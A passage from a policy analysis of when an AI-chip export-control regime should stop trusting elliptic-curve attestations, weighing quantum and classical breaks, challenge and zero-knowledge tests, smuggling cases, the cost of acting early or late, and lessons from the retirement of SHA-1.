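Hurst's objection is strong because the examples follow directly from approved lists that never included P-256. Schneier's report gives Valsorda some separate support, but the report relies on a single unnamed source. P-256 may well be weaker than people thought, but the advisory by itself is poor evidence of that.

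If Valsorda is right, the choice of curve matters much more than it does against a quantum computer, which might break P-384 within about 7 to 18 months of breaking P-256. Suppose, for illustration, that a new classical method takes only the square root of the usual number of steps. The number needed to break P-256 would fall from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, which is about 16 times the practical limit that Dallaire-Demers and colleagues suggested for ordinary computers. For P-384, it would fall from 2¹⁹² to 2⁹⁶, which is still far out of reach. A regime would have to stop relying on P-256 device keys as soon as it had a substitute, but it could keep accepting P-384 for a while.

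A P-384 device key would not prevent forgery if the root key above it in the certificate chain used P-256. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key remains at the top of the chain. If breaking one key cost $10 million, breaking 1,000 device keys would cost $10 billion, but a forger could instead break one root key for $10 million and use it to certify new keys in the names of all 1,000 chips. A regime could prevent this by recording every chip's public device key in advance and accepting no other. Makers could probably also certify existing P-384 device keys with a stronger root key, without changing the chips. Neither measure would protect a chip whose own device key uses P-256.

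If Hurst is right, the advisory gives a regime no new reason to treat the two curves differently, and the regime would need better evidence to distrust one kind of chip early. The plans for dealing with quantum computers would still apply to both kinds, since Hurst being right wouldn't make P-256 safe.

### How a trigger should describe a break

The December disclosures would have set off few of the triggers that people have proposed.

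| Trigger | Effect of the December 2026 disclosures |
|---|---|
| A quantum computer of a stated size | None, since nobody announced a machine |
| A solved problem on the ladder, or a claimed canary | None, since the companies published no solution |
| A forgery caught in use | None, since the agencies reported no forgery |
| An official finding that P-256 is unsafe | None, since the agencies named no algorithm |
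| An official finding that some cryptography in use is weaker | Triggered, but without showing which chips to distrust |

The first row shows the danger of defining a break as the arrival of a quantum computer. If the weakness is classical and does affect P-256, verifiers following that definition would keep accepting forged signatures even after the method became public. A better trigger would name the algorithm and cover any way of breaking it. This is an inference, and it holds even if the December findings concern something else, because governments have now treated a mathematical discovery by AI companies as a reason to hurry.

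The trigger should also include a limit on the number of steps the attack takes, because "broken" is too vague. Cryptographers would call a 256-bit curve broken by an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, since the curve is supposed to withstand about 2¹²⁸. But 2¹⁰⁰ steps is about a trillion times the practical limit of 2⁶⁰. A treaty could stop accepting P-256 once someone shows that finding a private key takes fewer than 2⁸⁰ steps. That threshold is about a million times the practical limit, so the parties would have some warning.

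One government may also know of a weakness long before others. American officials learned of this one from the companies, British officials from the Americans, and the public on 2 December. If the United States and China had been monitoring each other's chips under a treaty, and the weakness affected their keys, the Americans would have known for some time that both countries' attestations were less reliable than the Chinese believed. The treaty could require each party to report such a discovery within 30 days. That would be hard to enforce, but a party later found to have kept quiet would have broken an explicit promise.

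Both known discoverers went to the authorities, which is somewhat reassuring for people who favour waiting for a demonstrated attack, but we wouldn't know about anyone who found the same weakness and kept it secret. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. Two laboratories reached their results separately, which suggests that a third could do the same. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

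### Solving a fresh problem

A party that claims to be able to forge signatures can prove it without explaining how. Suppose the United States says it can break P-256 and China doubts it. Each side chooses a long random number and publishes its hash, which commits it to the number without revealing it. Then both reveal their numbers. They join the two together and turn the result into a point on the curve, as the designers of the ladder did with their two words. This point, Q, is a public key whose private key nobody knows. The Americans have 30 days to find the number k for which

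Q = kG,

where G is the curve's standard starting point. Chinese officials can check the answer on a laptop with software they wrote themselves.

The Americans could not have prepared the answer in advance, because Q depends on a Chinese number they hadn't seen. A spy could not have stolen k, because nobody had it. The answer is the same whether the solver used a quantum computer or new mathematics, so it reveals little about the method except that it takes no more than 30 days.

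A single solution puts every key on the curve in doubt. If a chip has private key d and public key P = dG, an attacker can choose a random number r and calculate P + rG, which is as random as the point in the test. If the method finds this point's private key, k, then d = k − r. Someone who can find the private keys of random points can therefore break any chip's key, with about the same amount of computation for each.

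This test exposes a false alarm, but it can't show that a party is unable to forge. A state with a secret quantum computer can decline the test or fail it on purpose. An honest party may also fail if it has found a real weakness but can't yet run the attack, or has learned from a spy that someone else can.

To test for a partial weakness, the parties could use a smaller problem, such as breaking a 160-bit key. The usual method would take about 2⁸⁰ steps, far more than anyone can perform, so a solution would prove that the solver had a better method. It would not show how well that method works on longer keys. If the method saved a factor of 2³⁰ at every length, breaking P-256 would still take about 2⁹⁸ steps. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how a solved 160-bit problem would affect their trust in the chips' attestations.

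### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Babbush and colleagues used one to support their estimate for an attack on Bitcoin's curve while keeping their circuits secret. What they proved concerns one component, which adds two points on the curve and accounts for most of the cost. The proof has five steps:

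1. The team builds the component from operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently, one input at a time. A quantum computer would run it on many inputs at once.
2. A checking program calculates a hash of the secret circuit and makes it public. This ties the proof to one particular circuit.
3. The program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs. Any change to the circuit produces different tests, so the designers cannot tailor it to pass them.
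4. The program simulates the circuit on every input and compares the results with the correct answers. It also counts the qubits and the Toffoli gates, and it stops with an error if the circuit gives a wrong answer or exceeds the stated limits.
5. Software called SP1 converts the record of this run into a short proof, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

The tests don't show that the circuit always works. If it were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all of them would be at most

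(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

That is good enough, because a circuit that fails on 1% of inputs makes Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

Ordinary arithmetic then leads from the component to the whole attack. The algorithm calls for 2 × 256 additions. The designers merge them in groups of 16, which leaves 32, and avoid four of those with a table of stored results and extra work on an ordinary computer. Each of the remaining 28 also needs table lookups that take 3 × 2¹⁶ gates. With the proven limit of 2.7 million gates for the version that uses fewer qubits, the total is

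28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million,

which is within the published figure of 90 million.

A chip regime could use such a proof to decide how large a quantum computer to worry about, but not to establish that someone has built one. An ordinary computer carried out every step of the proof, and Babbush and colleagues state that no machine capable of the attack exists. The proof also doesn't cover their estimate of half a million physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about hardware, and it applies to Bitcoin's curve, not to P-256 or P-384.

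The checking program also had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a proof more impressive than Google's, which Google's original software accepted. The company gave the program a circuit with invalid operation codes, which the program executed as Toffoli gates without counting them. The program also failed to check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits, so the company could reset qubits to zero at will, which breaks the rule that quantum gates must be reversible. The forged proof listed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used almost six million of those gates. Readers might have questioned a count of zero, but the same trick could have produced a believable number. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

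SP1 correctly proved that the checking program had accepted a hidden input, but the program could accept inputs it should have rejected. Rival governments would therefore have to audit the checking program together before relying on such a proof, and each might suspect the other of keeping quiet about a bug. Using a freshly generated problem requires much less trust, because each government can check the answer with one multiplication.

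The final form of Google's proof also relies on elliptic curves, of a type called pairing-friendly, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge it. If Valsorda is right that the December weakness extends to pairing-based cryptography, someone might be able to forge it without one. SP1 first makes a proof that relies on hash functions instead, but that version doesn't yet keep the input secret. Parties to a treaty about broken elliptic curves would need a system that relies on hash functions and also keeps the input secret.

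A proof of this kind also doesn't keep a method secret for long. Gidney, a co-author, didn't expect the proofs to "survive the year", because elliptic-curve circuits use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as other circuits, and an improvement to one tends to improve the rest. Outsiders matched the hidden design within about two months. A government that used such a proof to warn a rival would have to assume the rival could soon work out the method.

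Even so, this approach may suit a partial classical weakness better than a quantum attack. The discoverer could run a secret program on many small keys inside the proof system and count its steps. For a 48-bit key, the usual method takes about 2²⁴ steps, or 17 million. If the secret program needed only 100,000 on average, others would know it used a better method without learning what the method was. The test would have to generate a new curve as well as new keys, since someone who knows the curve beforehand can speed up the usual method with stored tables. The parties would still have to estimate how much the new method saves on a 256-bit key, and the discoverer might be the only one who knew enough to do that.

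## What it costs to act too early or too late

Whatever evidence a regime has, it will probably have to act before it is certain. It may act too early and reject attestations that nobody can forge, or act too late and accept attestations that somebody can forge. The best date depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Rejecting sound attestations

A regime that stops trusting attestations too early has to check working chips in some other way. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and location checks, in which a trusted "landmark" server times a chip's reply. A location check works only if the chip can use its device key to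 prove its identity, so a regime that no longer trusts the old keys has to rely on audits and certifications for those chips.

Location checks are cheap compared with the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes similar figures to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that allowed about $25,000 a year for each server. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said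 NVIDIA staff had told him they could track the chips. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June calls for an official analysis of the costs.

Inspections need not cost much more. As a rough illustration, suppose 200 foreign data centres each need a visit every three months, and each team of two inspectors can make 25 visits a year. That would take 32 teams, or 64 people. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that an employee of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, costs $240,000 a year, so the inspectors would cost about $15 million a year before travel. However, the Office expects the Act to add work for only ten employees, and its estimate leaves out what licensed exporters would spend.

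The regime would lose more from checking chips less often and in fewer places than it would lose in money. A landmark server can check a chip every hour, while these inspectors would come four times a year, and only where the host country lets them in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses the H200 chips, perhaps nearly a million of them, that the United States now allows NVIDIA to sell to China. It argues that the controls will depend on how credibly anyone can audit the chips in China, where American leverage is limited. If a regime rejected those chips' attestations, it might have no other evidence about them.

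A fake that could not pass an attestation check can still fool inspectors. The US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment concerning $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of the servers on to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas for auditors. Before a government inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's staff counted 2,107 servers in one audit. One defendant has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one is at large. Replicas that don't run can't sign attestations, so auditors would have caught them by switching the servers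 on and requesting attestations.

Auditors often find servers still in their boxes. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that customers often leave them packed for weeks or months, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). CSIS adds that some data centres have no internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing attestation does not prove that someone has diverted the chip. Because attestations never covered every chip, a regime loses less if it stops trusting them early.

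### Accepting forged attestations

If a regime acts too late, diverted chips appear to be where they should be. A company could get a licence for 10,000 chips in Malaysia, ship them to China and leave behind a decoy computer like the one described earlier, which signs with the chips' keys and passes the location checks. The regime would see a customer with a perfect record and may license another 10,000 chips, which it might have refused to do without any attestations.

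How quickly the damage grows depends on which key the forger breaks. A device key lets them clone one chip, while a root key lets them certify new device keys under any serial numbers they like, even for chips that never existed. The table shows the difference for 256-bit keys, assuming that breaking one takes 20 minutes on a fast quantum computer and a thousand times as long on a slow one.

| What the forger breaks | Chips it covers | Fast machine | Slow machine |
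|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | 1 | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 device keys | 10,000 | 4½ months | 380 years |
| One root key | Any number | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |

A P-384 root key would take about four times as long, which would hardly trouble a patient forger.

The harm may therefore come all at once. The owner of a slow quantum computer could hide about 26 more chips each year by breaking device keys, but breaking a root key would let the same owner hide every chip certified under it as soon as the calculation finished. The forger needs the quantum computer only once, because anyone with a copy of the recovered key can sign with it on a laptop. Babbush and colleagues describe a similar danger in some cryptocurrencies, where a single quantum calculation could produce a secret that attackers can reuse on ordinary computers.

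Valsorda (2026) warned in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that breaking even one key a month could be catastrophic. He was writing about internet security in general, but singled out hardware attestation, which he said "can't be relied upon" because its keys and roots are not post-quantum and he had heard of no progress in replacing them.

If the regime accepted only device keys it had recorded in advance, a forger would have to break them one by one. A slow quantum computer would then be nearly harmless, but a fast one could still break the keys for a large shipment of chips within months.

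### Choosing a date from the two costs

In a simple model, the regime stops accepting attestations at time T, and the best choice of T depends on the harm from acting too early or too late. Let *a* be the harm from each year of needless distrust, *b* the harm from each year of undetected exposure, and F(t) the probability that someone can forge attestations by time t.

Consider putting T off by one day. With probability F(T), someone can already forge, and the delay adds a day's worth of *b*. With probability 1 − F(T), nobody can, and it saves a day's worth of *a*. Delay is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost. Since F rises over time, the best date comes when the two are equal:

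b × F(T) = a × (1 − F(T)),

so

F(T) = a / (a + b).

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, b = a and the regime should stop trusting the attestations when the chance of a break reaches 50%. Estimates in Mosca and Piani's survey reach that level between mid-2036 and late 2040. If a year of exposure is four times as harmful as stopping a year too early, b = 4a and the threshold falls to 20%, which the estimates reach between early 2031 and early 2034.

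Any values for *a* and *b* are guesswork for now, but their ratio depends largely on how well the regime can manage without attestations. Suppose that sound attestations prevent harm worth H each year. When someone forges them in secret, the regime loses all of that protection, so b = H. When it distrusts them needlessly, it loses the same protection but knows about it, and can send inspectors instead. If the inspectors prevent a share r of the harm and cost c a year, then

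a = (1 − r) × H + c.

With no inspectors, *a* equals *b* and the threshold is 50%. If inspectors prevent three quarters of the harm and their cost is negligible, *b* = 4*a* and the threshold is 20%. So a regime with good inspectors should stop trusting the old attestations sooner than one with no replacement for them.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad exposure must be, relative to needless distrust, to justify a proposed date. In the earlier example, the distrust date is January 2031, when the chance of a break is 8% to 19%. That date is best only if a year of exposure is about 4 to 12 times as bad as a year of needless distrust. Accepting old attestations until the end of 2035 implies that it is roughly one to three times as bad.

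Valsorda's argument implies a much higher ratio. He wrote that the question is whether people are sure a code-breaking machine won't exist in 2030, not whether they are sure it will, and he did not see how a non-expert could put the chance below 1%. A 1% threshold means b = 99a. That may be reasonable for an engineer who can easily give users a better kind of signature. It is harder to justify for chips that can never get one and are in a country that won't admit inspectors. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrencies, argues that calls for urgent migration often overlook the costs and risks of moving too soon.

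### Where the formula falls short

The model treats *a* and *b* as constant, but needless distrust does less harm as old chips retire, and none once they are all gone. In the earlier example, the last old chip retires in January 2036. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the distrust date should be one of the survey's 50% dates, but these all fall after January 2036, so it would never take effect.

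That changes if a forger has a root key, because they can use the identities of old chips, or of imaginary ones, for as long as verifiers accept them. Suppose makers sold equal numbers of old chips each year until January 2030, *a* shrinks in proportion to the number still running, and *b* stays the same. The formula still works if it uses the values of *a* and *b* for each day. Half the old chips are still running in January 2033, so if *b* equaled *a* at the start, the threshold has fallen from 50% to 33% by then. In that case, the best date on the survey's two curves moves to between early 2033 and mid-2034. If *b* was four times *a* at the start, it moves to between late 2030 and mid-2032. In practice *b* would probably fall somewhat too, especially if the regime accepted only recorded device keys, so these dates are at the early end.

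The harm may also be a single large loss, such as a rival completing one secret military project, instead of a cost that builds up year by year. If that loss is L, waiting another year makes sense only while

h × L < a,

where h is the chance of a break during that year if none has happened yet. In 2031, h is about 4% on the survey's low curve and 7% on its high one. A loss as bad as 23 years of needless distrust would justify stopping by then on either curve, while one as bad as ten years would not justify it on either.

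F is also disputed. Gershteyn and Alber's forecast reaches 20% around 2036, about five years after the survey's high average does. The choice of forecast therefore matters about as much as whether exposure is equally harmful or four times as harmful. The model also assumes the regime picks its date once and learns nothing afterwards, so it is a better guide to choosing the first date than to deciding whether to move it later.

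### Cheating without forgery

Smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale without forging attestations. At the December hearing, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators find about a quarter of what smugglers divert. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier put the number for 2024 alone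 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The known cases differ greatly in size. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in total through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. In Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, the accused is a single technology company owner. Some cases involve insiders. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged an NVIDIA manager and eight other people over 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

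The largest unexplained gap concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, and that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling but was still investigating.

This supports the objection that quantum forgery may not be the weakest point. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and send them to China. A quantum computer wouldn't make that easier today, because exporters don't yet have to run location checks. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman backed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's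 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out from the House committee's text that even if the act passes, the Commerce Department could choose audits instead of location checks and would have a year to impose them. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random, which would give smugglers time to prepare.

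Once verifiers do demand attestations, a shell company with replicas will no longer be enough, and smugglers will look for the next easiest method.

| Way to hide a diverted chip | What each extra chip requires | Would a post-quantum device key prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show inspectors a replica | A replica and false labels | Yes, if they switch it on and check |
| Say the chip is switched off or offline | A believable excuse | No |
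| Extract its key from the hardware | Physical access and specialised tools | No |
| Break its device key | One run of a quantum computer | Yes, once verifiers reject the old key |
| Break the root key | Almost nothing after the first run | Yes, once verifiers reject the old root |

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key well before anyone has a code-breaking quantum computer. Tee and Happel designed their fingerprinting test because keys might be extracted this way. James Petrie, a chip security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), says NVIDIA's secret key is on the chip and difficult to remove. A thief would need highly specialised tools, but a state hiding its own chips could have the tools and plenty of time. A post-quantum key stored in the same place would be just as exposed to extraction.

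Remote forgery is easier to scale than extracting keys from individual chips. If ten laboratories could each extract one key a day, 10,000 chips would take them nearly three years, and an inspector might later notice the tampering. A forger with the root key needs no access to any chip, so they can forge attestations for chips diverted years earlier in another country without leaving any sign on the hardware.

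That reply is convincing about the attestations, but a perfect forgery would remove only one of the risks of smuggling. Someone still has to buy the chips, pack them and get them across a border, and any of the people involved may talk. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender once can reveal earlier shipments.

Other ways to cheat also affect the date, because they reduce H, the harm that sound attestations prevent. If H is $250 million a year, about what 10,000 H100 chips cost, and inspectors can prevent three quarters of that harm for $15 million a year, the formula gives a threshold of 24%. If most smugglers could get around the attestations and H were only $50 million a year, the threshold would rise to about 35% with the same inspectors. On the survey's curves, that would move the best date roughly two to three years later.

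## Rules that combine a date with a trigger

A regime can combine a date with a trigger. It can set a date for ending trust and bring it forward if news of an attack arrives, or it can let trust lapse by default unless someone decides to extend it. Browser makers used several rules of this kind between 2014 and 2017, when they retired the old hash function SHA-1.

### How browsers retired SHA-1

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, used to sign SHA-1 hashes of the certificates they issued. As with MD5 in the Flame attack, anyone who could find suitable collisions could forge certificates. In 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu showed how to find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of 2⁸⁰, though that was still too much work for anyone to carry out.

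The standards agency NIST set the first dates. In March 2006, it told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2010, according to a NIST policy page (2022). It did not disallow such signatures until the end of 2013, according to *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (NIST, 2017).

Google announced its plan for Chrome in September 2014. Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) said the web should move off SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack. Some certificate authorities objected to the schedule, according to *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* (2014). They cited a 2012 forecast that a collision would cost $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, which they took to mean that no attack would be practical until 2018. But in autumn 2015, Marc Stevens and two colleagues estimated the cost at only $75,000 to $120,000, according to CWI and Google (2017).

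On 23 February 2017, after most of the deadlines had passed, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues released two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash (*Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, 2017). Finding them took 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, a total of 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time.

| Change | First date set | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies stop signing with SHA-1 | End of 2010 | End of 2013 |
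| Authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites | 1 January 2016 | 1 January 2016, with a few exceptions |
| Chrome rejects all public SHA-1 certificates | 1 January 2017 | Late January 2017 |
| Firefox does the same | 1 January 2017 | 24 February 2017 |
| Microsoft's browsers do the same | 10 January 2017 | 9 May 2017 |

The dates drove most of the move away from SHA-1. On the day of the collision, sites that still relied on SHA-1 accounted for well under 0.1% of web traffic, according to Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017). Firefox stopped accepting their certificates for all users the next day, but the collision wasn't the reason. About a week earlier, a ticket in Mozilla's bug tracker, *Deprecate SHA-1 to 100% of Beta and Release Users* (jcj, 2017), had scheduled the change for that week. Microsoft (2017) blocked the certificates eleven weeks after the collision.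 The collision may have sped up that step, but Microsoft was already behind its own schedule.

Research had a clearer effect in October 2015, when the authorities were about to vote on a delay. Andrews (2015) proposed in *Ballot 152*, on behalf of the security company Symantec, to let them issue SHA-1 certificates for another year, because a few very large customers could not replace thousands of certificates in time. News of the cheaper attack arrived during the discussions, according to a message that Coclin (2015) quoted in *Ballot 152*. Symantec withdrew the proposal ten days after making it. It gave no reason, but the news probably helped to prevent the extension. The same research led browser makers to consider bringing the final cutoff forward to July 2016, according to Mozilla's *Continuing to Phase Out SHA-1 Certificates* and Garron and Benjamin's *An update on SHA-1 certificates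 in Chrome* (2015). They decided against it.

If the browser makers had waited for a public collision, they would not have started the change until February 2017. The change took Chrome more than two years, but Stevens and colleagues planned to release their code after 90 days.

Stevens thought the industry had been too slow, because many uses outside the web had no enforced deadline. In January 2026, nearly nine years after the collision, Dickson (2026), in *Voting Period Begins*, was still asking certificate authorities to revoke intermediate certificates signed with SHA-1.

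SHA-1 is a precedent for using fixed dates, but it was an easier case than AI chips. Researchers weakened it publicly over twelve years, and a website can replace its certificate in an afternoon.

### A latest date that a trigger can bring forward

The simplest combined rule ends trust at

T = min(D, E + w),

where D is the latest date, E is the date of the triggering event and w is the notice the regime gives after it. Google wrote a rule like this for companies that used SHA-1 on their internal networks. Whalley (2016), in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, let them continue until the first Chrome release after 1 January 2019, but warned that Google might end the exception sooner after "a serious cryptographic break".

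The date still applies if experts can't agree whether the trigger has been met. Hurst wrote that people don't need to settle his disagreement with Valsorda about the NSA's advisory to know what to do. That is true of migration, which both men want to speed up, but if a trigger depended on P-256 being broken, somebody would have to settle the disagreement.

Mozilla's SHA-1 policy had a trigger, but nobody was responsible for declaring that it had been met. The policy accepted SHA-1 until a practical attack on certificates was "imminent". In *Implementing a SHA-1 ban via Mozilla policy* (November 2016), Markham admitted that Mozilla had never told certificate authorities that an attack was imminent, so it couldn't claim that the clause was a ban. Researchers announced a SHA-1 collision less than four months later. One authority, GlobalSign, had set up new SHA-1 intermediates in 2016 for email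 and other uses, after finding nothing in the policy that forbade it.

An early trigger also surprises people who planned for the later date. In the same discussion, Phillip Hallam-Baker recalled browsers suddenly removing DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, from their lists of trusted authorities. He had supported the removal, but later heard at a conference that it had shut down the port of Amsterdam and left meat rotting on the quays. A chip regime can avoid that kind of surprise only by having its inspectors and post-quantum keys ready well before D. If someone breaks the keys in secret, the trigger doesn't fire, and the rule works like an ordinary fixed date.

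### Trust that expires unless renewed

Under a renewal rule, trust in the old attestations lapses on a set day unless the regime's members vote to extend it, perhaps for a year at a time, so whoever wants an extension has to make the case for it. The voting rule can make extensions harder to get. Symantec's proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers, so neither group could grant a delay alone. A treaty could similarly require every party's consent, although a state that suspected nothing might still vote for an extension that helped a secret forger.

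The weakness of these rules is that extensions reward people who didn't prepare. Markham reported in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (February 2016) that the payment company Worldpay needed nine new SHA-1 certificates within days, or more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working. Mozilla noted that payment companies had failed to upgrade such devices even though the deadlines were years old. These terminals are the closest parallel to AI chips that are already in service.

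First Data, another payment processor, gave its customers a deadline at the end of June 2016, then a second one when many missed it. Lamb (2016) reports in *SHA-1 exception First Data* that 300,000 customers, or a quarter, also missed the second deadline. A reply in *SHA-1 exception request* called such extensions a moral hazard because they penalised companies that had done the work on time.

A regime could grant each one-year extension only if a party halves the number of its chips that have only old keys, by replacing them or placing them under inspection. Four extensions would then leave a sixteenth of the original stock. The vote on an extension should also come at least a year before the lapse. Otherwise operators won't know whether to prepare, and a party could use the approaching deadline to demand unrelated concessions.

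### Staged distrust

Chrome withdrew trust in SHA-1 certificates in stages, putting pressure first on the owners of sites whose certificates lasted longest. In the first stage, sites with certificates that expired in 2017 or later got a padlock with a yellow triangle. The next version of Chrome removed the padlock from those sites and gave the triangle to sites whose certificates expired in the second half of 2016. The version after that put a red cross on the sites with the longest-lasting certificates.

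A chip regime could accept an attestation by itself at first, later accept it only alongside other evidence, and finally ignore it. This reflects how the value of an attestation fades. Suppose 5% of the chips declared at a site are really elsewhere. A chip that is present always passes the check, while a missing chip passes only if its owner can forge signatures, which has probability f. If a chip passes, the chance that it is missing is

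0.05f / (0.05f + 0.95).

That is about 0.5% if f is 10%, 2.6% if f is 50%, and 5% if forgery is certainly possible. At 50%, the check still removes about half of the original suspicion, so ignoring it would discard some evidence.

But a thousand valid signatures from one site are little better evidence than one, because a state that can forge one attestation can probably forge them all. The supporting evidence must also be independent of the key, so an inspection or a physical fingerprint would qualify but a location check would not. Each stage needs an end date, because a regime short of inspectors might accept weak evidence and stay in the middle stage for years.

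### Separate dates for new and deployed chips

Browser makers began to reject newly issued SHA-1 certificates a year before they planned to reject the rest. That protected users better than a similar rule would protect a chip regime. A collision attack works only if an authority signs a certificate that the attacker has prepared, so most of the danger ended when authorities stopped signing SHA-1 certificates. Symantec used this reasoning when it argued on behalf of First Data that the risk came from issuing certificates, not from how long they lasted.

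A forger with a quantum computer needs only the public key to fake an elliptic-curve signature. An early cutoff date for new chips means fewer will eventually lack a trusted key, but it doesn't make the chips already in service any harder to imitate.

An early date also gives buyers a reason to stock up. The reply to First Data mentions companies that stockpiled SHA-1 certificates before the deadline. A data-centre operator could similarly stockpile old chips if they were cheaper or easier to get. A forger with a root key could even certify a nonexistent chip with a manufacturing date before the cutoff. To enforce separate dates, the regime needs a record of which chips existed on the cutoff date.

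### A register of device keys

Such a record could be a register listing the serial number and public device key of every old chip. The maker compiles it from factory records, the regime closes it on the last day of sale, and both sign it with a post-quantum signature. From then on, a verifier accepts an attestation only if the signing key is in the register. It no longer needs the root key's elliptic-curve signature to confirm that the chip is real. Browsers already treat their root certificates this way. Chromium Blog explained that SHA-1 signatures on those certificates did no harm, because browsers recognise roots by their identity, not their signatures.

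The register would need only about 80 megabytes for a million chips, because a P-256 public key takes 64 bytes and a serial number perhaps 16. Each party to a treaty could keep its own copy and compare it with the others.

A forger who has broken the root key can't use it to invent devices, because the invented devices' keys would not be in the register. The forger can still clone registered chips, but has to break a separate key for each one, which for a large shipment is practical only with a fast quantum computer. Publishing only hashes of the keys would protect them from strangers, who can't attack a key they haven't seen. But the chip's owner, who may be the one who wants to cheat, can read the key from the chip.

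The regime must also compile the register before anyone can forge attestations, and should not build it from attestations collected over the internet. Otherwise the register may include chips that don't exist. Its signature must also remain secure over the long run. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the long-run mathematics of ML-DSA after its December result, while Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical and finds it reassuring that the AI companies looked and found nothing worse. A regime doesn't have to settle this disagreement if it adds a second signature that relies only on a hash function. Such signatures are large, but the register needs only one.

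### Three rules in four scenarios

The following comparison uses three rules:

- Rule A distrusts old attestations on 1 January 2031.
- Rule B distrusts them one year after a public demonstration that someone can break the keys.
- Rule C does whichever comes first.

Every event happens on 1 January. The last old chip retires in 2036, when the regime deletes the old keys in any case. If X is the date of the break and T is the date of distrust, exposure lasts T − X years when the break comes first, and needless distrust lasts X − T years when distrust comes first. Both counts stop in 2036.

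| Scenario | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public break in 2034 | 2034 − 2031 = 3 needless | 2035 − 2034 = 1 exposed | 2034 − 2031 = 3 needless |
| Secret break in 2029, revealed in 2033 | 2031 − 2029 = 2 exposed | 2034 − 2029 = 5 exposed | 2031 − 2029 = 2 exposed |
| No break before 2036 | 2036 − 2031 = 5 needless | None | 2036 − 2031 = 5 needless |
| Non-quantum break in 2027, made public in 2028 | 2031 − 2027 = 4 exposed | 2029 − 2027 = 2 exposed | 2029 − 2027 = 2 exposed |
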